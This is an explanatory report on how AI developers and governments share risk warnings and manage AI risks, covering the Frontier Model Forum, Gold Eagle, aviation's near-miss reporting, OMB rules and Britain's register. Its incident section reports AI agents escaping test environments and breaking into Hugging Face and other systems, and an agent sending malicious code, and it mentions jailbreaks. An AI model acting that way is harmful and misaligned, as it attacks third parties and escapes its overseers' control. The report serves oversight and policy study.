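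### Four kinds of warning

Threat information describes attackers and their methods. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a widespread attack in February 2026 in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services and relied on stolen passwords. A company that caught this attacker could have told the other AI companies what to look for.

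A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Whoever finds one normally tells the software's maker privately, waits for a fix and then publishes the details. Publishing before a fix is ready would help attackers, but users who never hear about the flaw have little reason to install the fix.

An incident is an event that caused harm, and a near miss is one that almost did. In AISI's July test, for example, an agent sent malicious code to a volunteer, who refused it. A developer gives early notice of a dangerous capability by telling others what a model can do before anyone has misused it.

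| What people share | Usual sender | Usual receiver | What protects the sender | What the receiver can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat information | Companies and agencies that spot an attack | Other companies, sector centres, the Department of Homeland Security | The 2015 information-sharing law, or a contract | Block the attacker and watch for the same methods |
| Software vulnerabilities | Researchers, and developers whose models find flaws | The software's maker, often through a government platform | Anonymity if the sender wants it, and probably the 2015 law | Fix the flaw and distribute the fix |
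| Incidents and near misses | The company whose system misbehaved | Peers, outside investigators, or an authority where a law such as California's SB 53 applies | Very little | Learn from it, investigate or punish |
| Early notice of a capability | The developer | Government testers and selected defenders | Confidentiality terms | Test the model and strengthen defences |

The protection is weakest for incidents, where the sender may be at fault. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies should share near misses through voluntary channels and that only defined, serious events should require a formal report to an authority. Companies would share fewer near misses with their peers if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report them. This reasoning seems right, although the Forum's members are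 the companies that would have to report. Lawmakers can avoid the problem by basing the duty on the event itself, so that a company must report it whether or not it has told anyone else.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum is a nonprofit that AI developers support, and its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. It covers three subjects:

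- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to get into or manipulate models without permission;
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

A company that receives information can use it only for listed safety and security purposes. If Google learns of a jailbreak that works on an OpenAI model, it can test and repair its own models, but it can't use the weakness in its advertising because that isn't a listed purpose. The Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that the staff who fix these problems would get information they could use.

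The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, says members have shared information on all three subjects, including collections of jailbreaks, and used it to write guidance and build test data on dangerous biology and hacking requests. The Forum doesn't say how many warnings members shared or name any product that changed as a result, so this is weaker evidence than OpenAI's specific account of the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. The Forum can't describe individual flaws because of confidentiality, but it could publish the number of warnings without helping attackers.

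The most specific report of sharing concerns distillation, in which a company trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. *Frontier Model Forum*, a post on a marketing blog, cites Bloomberg for the claim that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect Chinese developers distilling their models. Distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, so the companies had a safety reason to cooperate. They also had a commercial reason, because they lose customers to distilled models. Developers share warnings most readily when they benefit too, but a developer has much less to gain from telling rivals that its next model has a dangerous new skill, because that would also reveal how far ahead it is.

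xAI does not belong to the Forum, and neither does any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring how to share with governments. Its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June that many developers already have their own channels to the government, including through CAISI. In Meserole (2026), *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, he asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share, and on when the public could obtain information that a company had given an agency voluntarily.

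### Sector centres

Other industries have shared warnings for much longer. In 1998 the Clinton administration encouraged critical industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, and banks opened one the next year. A bank that sees a new kind of attack reports it to the centre, whose staff can pass on a warning without naming the bank. Each member shares a little information and receives the warnings of all the others. A member can free-ride by receiving warnings without contributing any, but the staff know who contributes.

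The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a similar centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) with help from CAISI. The centre would share AI-related security warnings across critical infrastructure, so it could reach the hospitals and water companies that the Forum leaves out.

Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions. He runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in this, but he is probably right about speed because sharing depends on trust that takes years to develop. But the existing channels are separate. The Forum's members know what models can do, while the sector centres know which pumps and hospital networks are out of date.

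*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research, ranks better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among AI security priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the testing firm whose misconfigured evaluation led to Meta's incident. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several of its recommendations. The firm has less to gain from the one on information sharing than from those on testing and auditing.

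### The 2015 law and what it protects

Companies used to have a legal reason to keep quiet. Before 2015, Lawfare recalls, their lawyers warned that sharing threat data could expose them to lawsuits and antitrust claims. The fear held companies back even where the risk was small, and a 2014 statement by the antitrust agencies that most such sharing was lawful did not end it. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. (Its initials are also those of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, which is a different thing.)

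Suppose a power company notices an AI agent trying stolen passwords on its network. It removes customers' personal details and sends a description of the attack to DHS and to other power companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the Act protects the company from liability for sharing, including antitrust liability, and exempts the message from public records laws. In an enforcement action, regulators can't use what the company tells the government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The protection against lawsuits is strongest when the company sends the message through official DHS channels, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

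The Act protects a company from lawsuits over sharing a warning, but customers could still sue over the break-in itself if the company had neglected its security. This limits how much the Act can help AI developers, whose most useful warnings may be about their own mistakes.

Legal protection also hasn't been enough to make companies share much with the government. In April 2025, *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, reported that sharing with DHS had fallen to an all-time low. Some companies still worried about liability, while others got little back from agencies or received too much low-value data. CNAS still credits the law with strengthening American cyber defences. The two findings can be consistent because the Act also covers sharing between companies, which DHS's figures would miss.

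The Act does not mention AI either. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quoted Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share threat data. He thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but wanted Congress to add subjects such as distillation. A warning that a model could help someone make a pathogen would be hard to fit into a cybersecurity law. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), GAO's experts named uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools.

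The law lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, when Congress renewed it retroactively. Its latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026. The House's defence bill would extend the law to 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and 35 business associations support this. The Senate's version has no such extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't accept a long renewal unless Congress also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

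On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune began the process for a vote on a combined bill that would fund the government and might include the defence bill, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). Negotiators had not released the bill's text.

Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the uncertainty, although it may have discouraged newcomers. Companies that already trust each other seem able to keep sharing through a short gap, particularly when they expect Congress to cover it retroactively. The possible effect on newcomers matters more for AI, where most of the relationships are new.

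### Gold Eagle

The executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury and CISA to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Models had begun to find flaws faster than people could fix them, and nobody was coordinating the search. If five teams run the same model over the same piece of software and each reports the same 20 flaws, its maintainer gets 100 reports. Much of this software is open-source, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. Volunteer maintainers told Cybersecurity Dive that AI-written bug reports were overwhelming them, and that some of the reports were startlingly accurate.

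Anyone can report a software flaw to Gold Eagle, which checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it. A report that passes becomes a case in VINCE, an existing platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs for CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The finder, the software's maker and CISA use VINCE to work on the fix, and CISA aims to have all three disclose the flaw at the same time. VINCE accepts anonymous reports, though CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* notes that anonymity limits how far a reporter can take part in the discussion.

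The clearinghouse can't order private companies to fix flaws. CISA can order only civilian federal agencies to do so, and in June it gave them as little as three days to fix the most dangerous ones.

Some security experts think the government has oversold Gold Eagle, its vulnerability clearinghouse, but that it could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). Industry has started similar programmes. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard runs Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Having several clearinghouses could recreate the duplication that Gold Eagle is meant to end.

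At the launch, officials said the system was already taking in and checking reports. They did not name the companies involved, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that they had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. Protection matters because a list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a hacker. Anthropic has said it will take part. The best measure of whether Gold Eagle works would be how many flaws are repaired because of it and how long the repairs take.

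Gold Eagle also relies on the 2015 Act. An official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act isn't renewed (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), another Wiley Rein note, suggests that contracts between participants could provide some protection if the Act lapses. But a contract binds only its signers, so it couldn't stop a competitor that hadn't signed from bringing an antitrust claim.

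### How aviation collects its near misses

Aviation has run a confidential reporting system for half a century. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no good way to warn other airlines' pilots.

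The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which understands aviation and has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. The FAA pays for the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but sees the reports only after NASA has removed the details that identify people.

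A pilot, controller or mechanic who has made or seen a mistake fills in a form. NASA's analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions. They then stamp the date on the part of the form with the reporter's name and return it without keeping a copy. The anonymous version goes into a database that anyone can search. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it.

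The stamped slip is worth keeping. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence, provided that the pilot:

- sent the report within ten days;
- broke the rule by accident;
- was not involved in a crash or a crime;
- had no other violation in the previous five years.

The FAA can still record the violation, so the immunity is limited, and a reckless pilot gets nothing from it.

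NASA has received about two million reports, and in recent years around 100,000 a year. With so many reports, its analysts can find problems that one case would not reveal. They found, for example, that crews often confused 10,000 feet with 11,000 feet because "one zero thousand" and "one one thousand" sound alike over the radio. A pilot who made this mistake once might have blamed tiredness. Because people choose whether to send reports and nobody verifies most of them, they can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

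### What AI would need to copy it

AI has no neutral body like NASA to receive reports of mistakes. Neither CAISI nor the Forum can punish developers, but CAISI belongs to a government that forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models in June, and the Forum depends on the companies whose mistakes would be reported to it. A university or a national laboratory might be a more neutral recipient if it had enough technical staff and secure premises.

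Removing names would also hide less in AI reports than in aviation reports. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and a report that an airliner crew misheard an altitude could be about any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so if a report said that an unreleased model had broken into a company that hosts other developers' models, most people in the industry could guess who had built it. Reports by individual engineers about smaller failures would be easier to anonymize, but many of those engineers have signed confidentiality agreements.

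The immunity that the FAA offers pilots who report safety problems would also be harder to copy for AI developers. The FAA can promise not to use its own penalties, which covers much of what a pilot fears. An AI developer also fears lawsuits from victims, and only legislation could limit those. Legislators would have good reason to hesitate, since victims should not lose their claims because a company reported an incident. Regulators might be able to make a narrower promise not to fine a company for an unintentional near miss that it reported promptly.

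Aviation also requires investigations of crashes, so nobody has to rely on voluntary confidential reports to learn about the worst events. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harm that appears after release, and note that existing regulators could often act on the reports without new powers over AI. Existing public databases of AI incidents depend largely on news coverage, so they miss most of what companies keep to themselves.

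### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The summer of 2026 provided a test of how warnings about incidents travel.

- **July:** OpenAI's agents leave a test environment and break into the systems of Hugging Face.
- **By the start of August:** OpenAI and Anthropic have each told the public that their models broke into other companies' systems.
- **August:** Officials present their testing framework to the developers, and OpenAI asks California for stricter rules.

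Meta then disclosed the break-in that followed Irregular's mistake.

To the companies' credit, the public learned about the incidents fairly quickly, but the victims might have found the break-ins anyway. A near miss that stays inside a developer's own network has no outside victim who might discover it, so a system like NASA's would be most useful for those cases.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all had models attack real targets during tests, and each disclosed its failure separately. AISI said its risky setup had been common practice. A shared channel could have let the first organisation to notice the problem warn every other laboratory that day to check its internet access. Organisations can also warn others through public statements, but these usually come later, after lawyers have reviewed them. AISI published a detailed account within about ten days, so the delay need not last months.

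Speaking openly can expose companies to legal and regulatory scrutiny, since California's lawsuit and the European Commission's questions came after the disclosures. The authorities had reason to act, because Hugging Face was a victim and deserved an investigation. But their actions also give the next company a reason to say as little as the law allows.

### The lattice results

Anthropic's cryptography disclosure in November went more smoothly. Lattice cryptography is meant to protect data even from quantum computers, and governments have begun moving to it.

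- **30 November:** Anthropic publishes four papers containing results that an internal Claude model found. One describes an attack that would need a quantum computer, while the others support the security of some lattice systems.
- **Also in November:** A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, publishes an initial assessment. It finds that the attack does not break the current American standards, expects the attack to improve, and advises organisations to continue the move to quantum-resistant systems.
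- **3 December:** NIST, which wrote those standards, says it has assessed the results and remains confident in them.

The panel's assessment appeared by the day Anthropic published its results, so the panel's members almost certainly saw the results before the public did. Anyone who read an alarming headline could also read what independent experts thought. A computer could check the proofs, so nobody had to trust Anthropic about the mathematics. NIST was an obvious recipient because it could change the standards if necessary.

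Much of the difference from the Hugging Face case comes from the kind of news Anthropic was sharing. Anthropic had done nothing wrong and could expect credit for the discovery. The attack needed a quantum computer more powerful than any that exists, so a few days' delay harmed nobody. A channel that works well for a mathematical result might still fail when a developer has to admit that its own model attacked someone.

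The same week, American officials urged organisations to replace their current encryption faster because of unpublished discoveries. Britain's cybersecurity agency said these were separate from Anthropic's results. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but outsiders could not check that. Secrecy was probably sensible if publication would have helped attackers, but it meant people had to judge the warning by how much they trusted the officials.

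### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave early notice of what Claude Mythos Preview could do by restricting access to it. Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking for general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for security professionals it trusts.

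Defenders could run Mythos Preview on their own code and see what an attacker would find, instead of relying on a description of the danger. They also had time to act, because Anthropic did not release Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, until 9 June, about nine weeks after Mythos Preview. The government's scheme, by comparison, allows up to 30 days.

The urgency of the warning is debatable. Meserole told Congress that the hacking abilities of models like Mythos were in line with a long trend. He said researchers had forecast a score of 87% on a well-known software engineering test for early 2026, and Mythos reached 93%. Epoch AI studied hacking specifically and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Even if Meserole is right, many officials were surprised,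 so they had not gotten enough warning from published trends.

Like the lattice disclosure, Glasswing let recipients check the warning and act on it before everyone else found out. Anthropic did not have to admit a fault, and it gained publicity and goodwill. But Anthropic chose whom to invite, and a software maker it left out had to wait. Meserole said the greatest danger was to small operators in sectors such as water and health care, which often have weak defences. Few of them could run a frontier model on their own systems, so the warning helps them only when a supplier sends a fix and somebody installs it.

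## How government agencies adopt AI risk practices themselves

The commercial pressures that push firms towards AI risk practices are weak for government agencies, which have no competitors and few customers who could leave. A person on disability benefit who distrusts how the benefits agency uses AI can't move to another one. Agencies instead answer to the centre of government, auditors, budget-setters and the press. These pressures can conflict, as when the White House tells agencies both to manage the risks of AI and to adopt it faster. Agencies may also have no funds for a test that nobody foresaw, because they start planning a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

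### The OMB memos

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how American agencies use AI. In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply. Some asked for more time, most often to complete independent evaluations and impact assessments and to reduce newly found risks, according to a government web page, *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*.

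Under President Trump, OMB replaced that memo on 3 April 2025 but kept most of the practices. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies them to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services such as housing, credit or benefits. The 2024 test also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome. OMB lists 15 categories that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting and benefit fraud detection.

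An agency that uses high-impact AI must:

1. test the system before using it, and plan how to reduce the risks;
2. write an impact assessment, which a colleague who did not help develop the system reviews and the official who accepts the risk signs;
3. monitor the system for errors and harm;
4. train the staff who operate it;
5. keep people accountable for it, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give the people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
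7. let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had a year to comply. After 3 April 2026 they had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't follow the required practices, with two exceptions. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer has to renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the practices, and the memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems.

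OMB's memo gives agencies orders, so they have less choice than a company that signs a pledge. But the memo sets no fines, and OMB wrote that it creates no rights for the public. If an agency skips a required test, a claimant who loses a payment has to find some other law to sue under.

### Buying a benefits-fraud model

Suppose an agency pays benefits to a million people, 10,000 of whom are cheating. It buys a model that scores every claim and sends the most suspicious ones to investigators. (The agency and its numbers are invented.)

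An agency that uses a model to detect fraud must first decide whether the model is high-impact. OMB presumes that it is, but only where the AI's output is a principal basis for what the agency does. If a flag stops a payment automatically, the model is clearly high-impact. If an investigator reviews each flag first, an official can argue in writing that the investigator's judgement is the real basis, in which case none of the seven practices apply. How plausible that argument is depends on the investigators' workload. If the model flags 50,000 people a year and the agency has ten investigators, each must handle about 20 cases a working day, or one every 24 minutes. At that speed they will probably defer to the model often.

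The agency could also call the first year a pilot. People should be able to opt out of a pilot "when possible", but the agency could reasonably say that this isn't possible for a fraud check, because fraudsters would be the first to opt out. Agencies are supposed to apply the minimum practices to pilots where practicable, and they judge for themselves what is practicable.

Suppose the agency accepts the high-impact label and has to test the model, but the vendor won't show its code. OMB requires an agency without access to either query the system and study its outputs or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The agency runs the model on a year of old claims. It flags 50,000 people and catches 8,000 of the 10,000 known fraud cases, so the vendor can truthfully advertise that it finds 80% of known fraud. But 42,000 of the people it flagged, or 84%, had no known fraud. The share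 who were actually honest is probably a little lower, because old records count undetected fraud as honest. OMB sets no maximum error rate, so an official could accept this one and sign. The test is still worth doing, because the agency now knows that a flag alone is a very poor reason to stop a payment.

The independent review is harder because the agency's two data scientists both helped choose and adapt the model. The chief AI officer could waive the review, but would have to justify the waiver publicly. The agency could also use the model without a review or a waiver. That would break the rules, but it would take less paperwork, and outsiders would see only a gap in a spreadsheet.

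The appeals practice is the easiest to satisfy, because the agency already hears appeals about benefits and can extend that process. But none of the seven practices expressly requires the agency to tell claimants that a model flagged their claims, and claimants who don't know about the model will have trouble challenging it.

### What the inventories show

The gap would appear in the agency's inventory, a public list of its AI uses that a 2022 law requires most agencies to publish every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes nine questions about risk management for each deployed high-impact use. Agencies can withhold details that the law protects, but they can't withhold information to avoid embarrassment. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish an inventory.

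The 2025 inventories listed 3,611 AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings put it at 69%. Government Executive started from a 2024 total of 1,757, and Brookings apparently started from about 2,130. Some of the growth is only better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which is more than a quarter of the increase on Brookings' figures. It told FedScoop that it had mainly begun to list research projects it used to leave out.

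Agencies rated 445 of the uses, or 12%, as high-impact. Under the broader 2024 test, the share was 16.5%. Among uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 175 kept the stricter label, 32 lost it and eight gained it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. The 32 included machine learning that sorts threats at FBI field offices, where a person makes the final decision but a threat that the model ranks low may get little human attention. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies also placed 110 uses in a new category for those "presumed" high-impact but found not to be. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all.

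Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required risk information. This is better evidence of poor reporting than of poor practice, since an agency may test a system and never fill in the form. The study, published on 15 April 2026, may also have missed updates that agencies posted around the 3 April deadline. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline, and the answers varied widely.

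| Agency | What it had done by mid-April 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Veterans Affairs | Answered the risk questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short; rated one use high-impact |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, though its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished |
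| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, both at one laboratory, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

The deadline had some effect, because agencies withdrew systems and Veterans Affairs documented 90 of them. But agencies could also avoid the requirements by relabelling a system. The Energy Department's relabelling looks reasonable, since the tools included Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, which isn't normally the basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The missing updates are more worrying, because Homeland Security uses Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database.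 The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, though it had known about the deadline for a year.

FedScoop found almost no waivers. The clearest example was at the Energy Department, whose chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos that the department did not rate high-impact. Some agencies have set a strict standard for waivers, such as the National Archives, which allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. Agencies may have issued few waivers because they were meeting the requirements, but with so many answers missing, it is more likely that they found it easier to relabel a system or leave a question blank than to ask for a waiver.

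### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checks whether agencies follow these rules, but it can only recommend changes. In December 2023 it made recommendations to 19 agencies, and ten agreed with the ones they received. According to Biometric Update's *US agencies not complying with AI laws and rules*, 15 agencies had to correct their inventories, some of which listed projects that weren't AI, and 12 agencies had not met other requirements.

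The Small Business Administration did not publish the legally required inventory of its AI uses from 2021 to 2024. It posted its first in March 2026, listing seven uses that officials described as far from fully implemented, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). The agency probably had little to hide, and it failed to publish for years mostly because it faced no penalty. A larger agency with more to report would not have been penalized either.

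Even a complete inventory can give the public little information. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. Many of the 126 dealt with tax compliance and fraud. Publishing details of these uses might help people cheat, as with the benefits model, but these uses also lead to investigations of individuals.

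In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials at all five agencies examined said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. At Veterans Affairs, the shortage caused problems before there was any system to test, because the team buying a tool to speed up benefits claims struggled to write criteria for comparing the bids. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal adverts for technical jobs since 2016 and found that fewer than 3% mentioned AI skills. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, only 160 adverts for full-time posts explicitly required them. Agencies had hired many of their AI specialists shortly before the 2025 workforce cuts, which made those people easier to dismiss, though Brookings couldn't tell how many had left.

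**Vendors.** Contractors were involved in building 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies reported who built them. An agency can test a contractor's system only as far as the contract allows. To meet a deadline, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a tool that drafts disaster plans, and then found that it couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. Another FEMA team couldn't share a damage-mapping model's results with state partners because it hadn't bought the rights to the data. Other agencies could avoid these mistakes if they heard about them, but none of the four whose purchases GAO studied in depth systematically collected such lessons. All four agreed to start doing so.

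**Old systems.** The 2025 memo applies to AI that agencies already use as well as to new purchases, but an agency can assess only the systems it knows about. The IRS listed 10 AI uses in August 2022 and 126 less than three years later. It had used AI for years, so some of the additions may have been old systems it had not reported. Many older systems fall outside the rules because OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which wrongly told large numbers of welfare recipients that they owed money, relied on a simple rule that averaged a person's annual income over the year. Under the memo, an American agency could probably run a similar system without an impact assessment.

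Even an agency that followed every rule would still face some risks. In a separate March 2026 report, GAO found that OMB's guidance doesn't fully address the main privacy risks. This gap matters for a model that searches the records of a million claimants.

### Cities and states that share the work

OMB's memos don't bind states or cities. *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026), by Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments with technology, found that most states were still at an early stage with AI. Some were building governance frameworks, but very few had made AI part of their core operations and measured the results well.

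Any public body can use the NIST framework voluntarily, but it is hard to say how many do, even among federal agencies, because OMB's inventory form has no field for it. An agency that follows the memo will do some of what the framework recommends, since an impact assessment resembles the framework's map function. The Federation of American Scientists has urged states to adopt standard contract clauses aligned with the framework and to require a fact sheet from every AI vendor, which suggests that most states don't yet do so.

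There is better evidence about the GovAI Coalition, which began with a problem like the benefits agency's. In 2023 the city of San José asked companies how their AI products used data and protected privacy, and the companies were reluctant to answer. According to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, other cities had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met that November. In March 2024 they published a set of free templates. A town with no AI specialist can copy an AI policy and, as a GovAI Coalition letter explains, a plan for responding to incidents. It can also send vendors the coalition's AI FactSheet, a standard form about their products, which is harder for vendors to ignore when several hundred cities ask the same questions.

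The GovAI Coalition has grown quickly, and by April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026). Those agencies equal only about 1% of the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States, though many of those governments are tiny bodies such as water districts. Free-riding does little harm, because a town can copy a policy and contribute nothing without leaving the others worse off. But somebody has to write the templates and keep them up to date, and San José did much of that work. Its council has voted to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit that can raise money from donors.

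There is less evidence of use. In August 2025 the GovAI Coalition reported that members had based their own AI policies on its templates, submitted more than 100 contracts that other agencies could use, and shared more than 50 examples of government AI. It did not say how many agencies had adopted a policy, or how many vendors had been rejected because of a completed FactSheet. Joining requires little of an agency, so the coalition's count of 900 members doesn't show how many agencies check what they buy.

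### Britain's register, before and after

Britain moved from a voluntary standard to a mandatory one, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, launched in November 2021, is a template that public bodies use to describe an algorithmic tool, including what it does, the data it uses and its risks. The government publishes the completed records online. In February 2024 it announced that central departments would have to use the standard, and it began phasing in the requirement that March.

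| Date | Records published in total | What had changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 6 | The requirement was three months old |
| January 2025 | 33 | Officials were working through departments in phases |
| May 2025 | 59 | The government was about to issue a clearer template |
| Spring 2026 | 125 | Public bodies had had tailored help since July 2025, and departments had met a December deadline |

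The first figure follows from the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), which reported a total of 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. The later total comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*, on the OECD's AI site. At the pace of the voluntary years, agencies would have added two or three records in 12 months.

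That is a large difference, but the requirement wasn't the only thing that changed. An official who ran the rollout told the Open Government Partnership that teams don't submit records straight away just because they agreed to in a meeting. Her team had ministers' backing and worked with chief data officers to find the tools in each department, according to the partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, also criticised the total of 33 and asked for an update on compliance within six months, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. Departments were probably also using more AI by then, so they had more to report.

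Some records also came from bodies that the rule didn't cover. Of 36 records published in the months before May 2025, ten came from local councils and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Voluntary reporting therefore also seems to have risen once a team was available to help and more records were being added to the register. The requirement alone can't explain those ten, though it may be why the team had the staff and authority to help.

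The standard requires disclosure but sets no minimum for testing, so more records don't mean better tools. The register is also incomplete. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by December 2025 departments had published records for every tool within the rules that they had identified by that March, so any tools they overlooked are still missing. Old technology has slowed Britain too. A plan to measure what outdated systems cost the government has slipped from January to autumn 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), which summarises a letter from the responsible department.

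The British standard covers more kinds of software than OMB's memo because it applies to algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, whether or not they use AI. A simple rule like Robodebt's would count. But the standard doesn't bind English councils, which decide who gets social housing and help with council tax. Some publish records anyway. Camden, in London, has described RentSense, a tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent so staff can offer them support.

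## Antitrust limits on cooperation between developers

American antitrust law restricts what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can agree with each other, even for the sake of safety, because they are competitors. The cities in the GovAI Coalition can copy one another's AI policies freely, partly because they don't compete for customers. A developer can decide alone to slow down without breaking any antitrust rule, but if it slows down because its rivals have promised to do the same, the promise may be illegal.

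### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade. Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable. The law firm Holland & Knight describes both in an article on pacing agreements, in which developers agree to slow down together.

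Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking what effect they had on the market. The standard examples are price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up customers and agreeing to restrict output. The companies can't defend themselves by showing that prices stayed reasonable or that they meant well.

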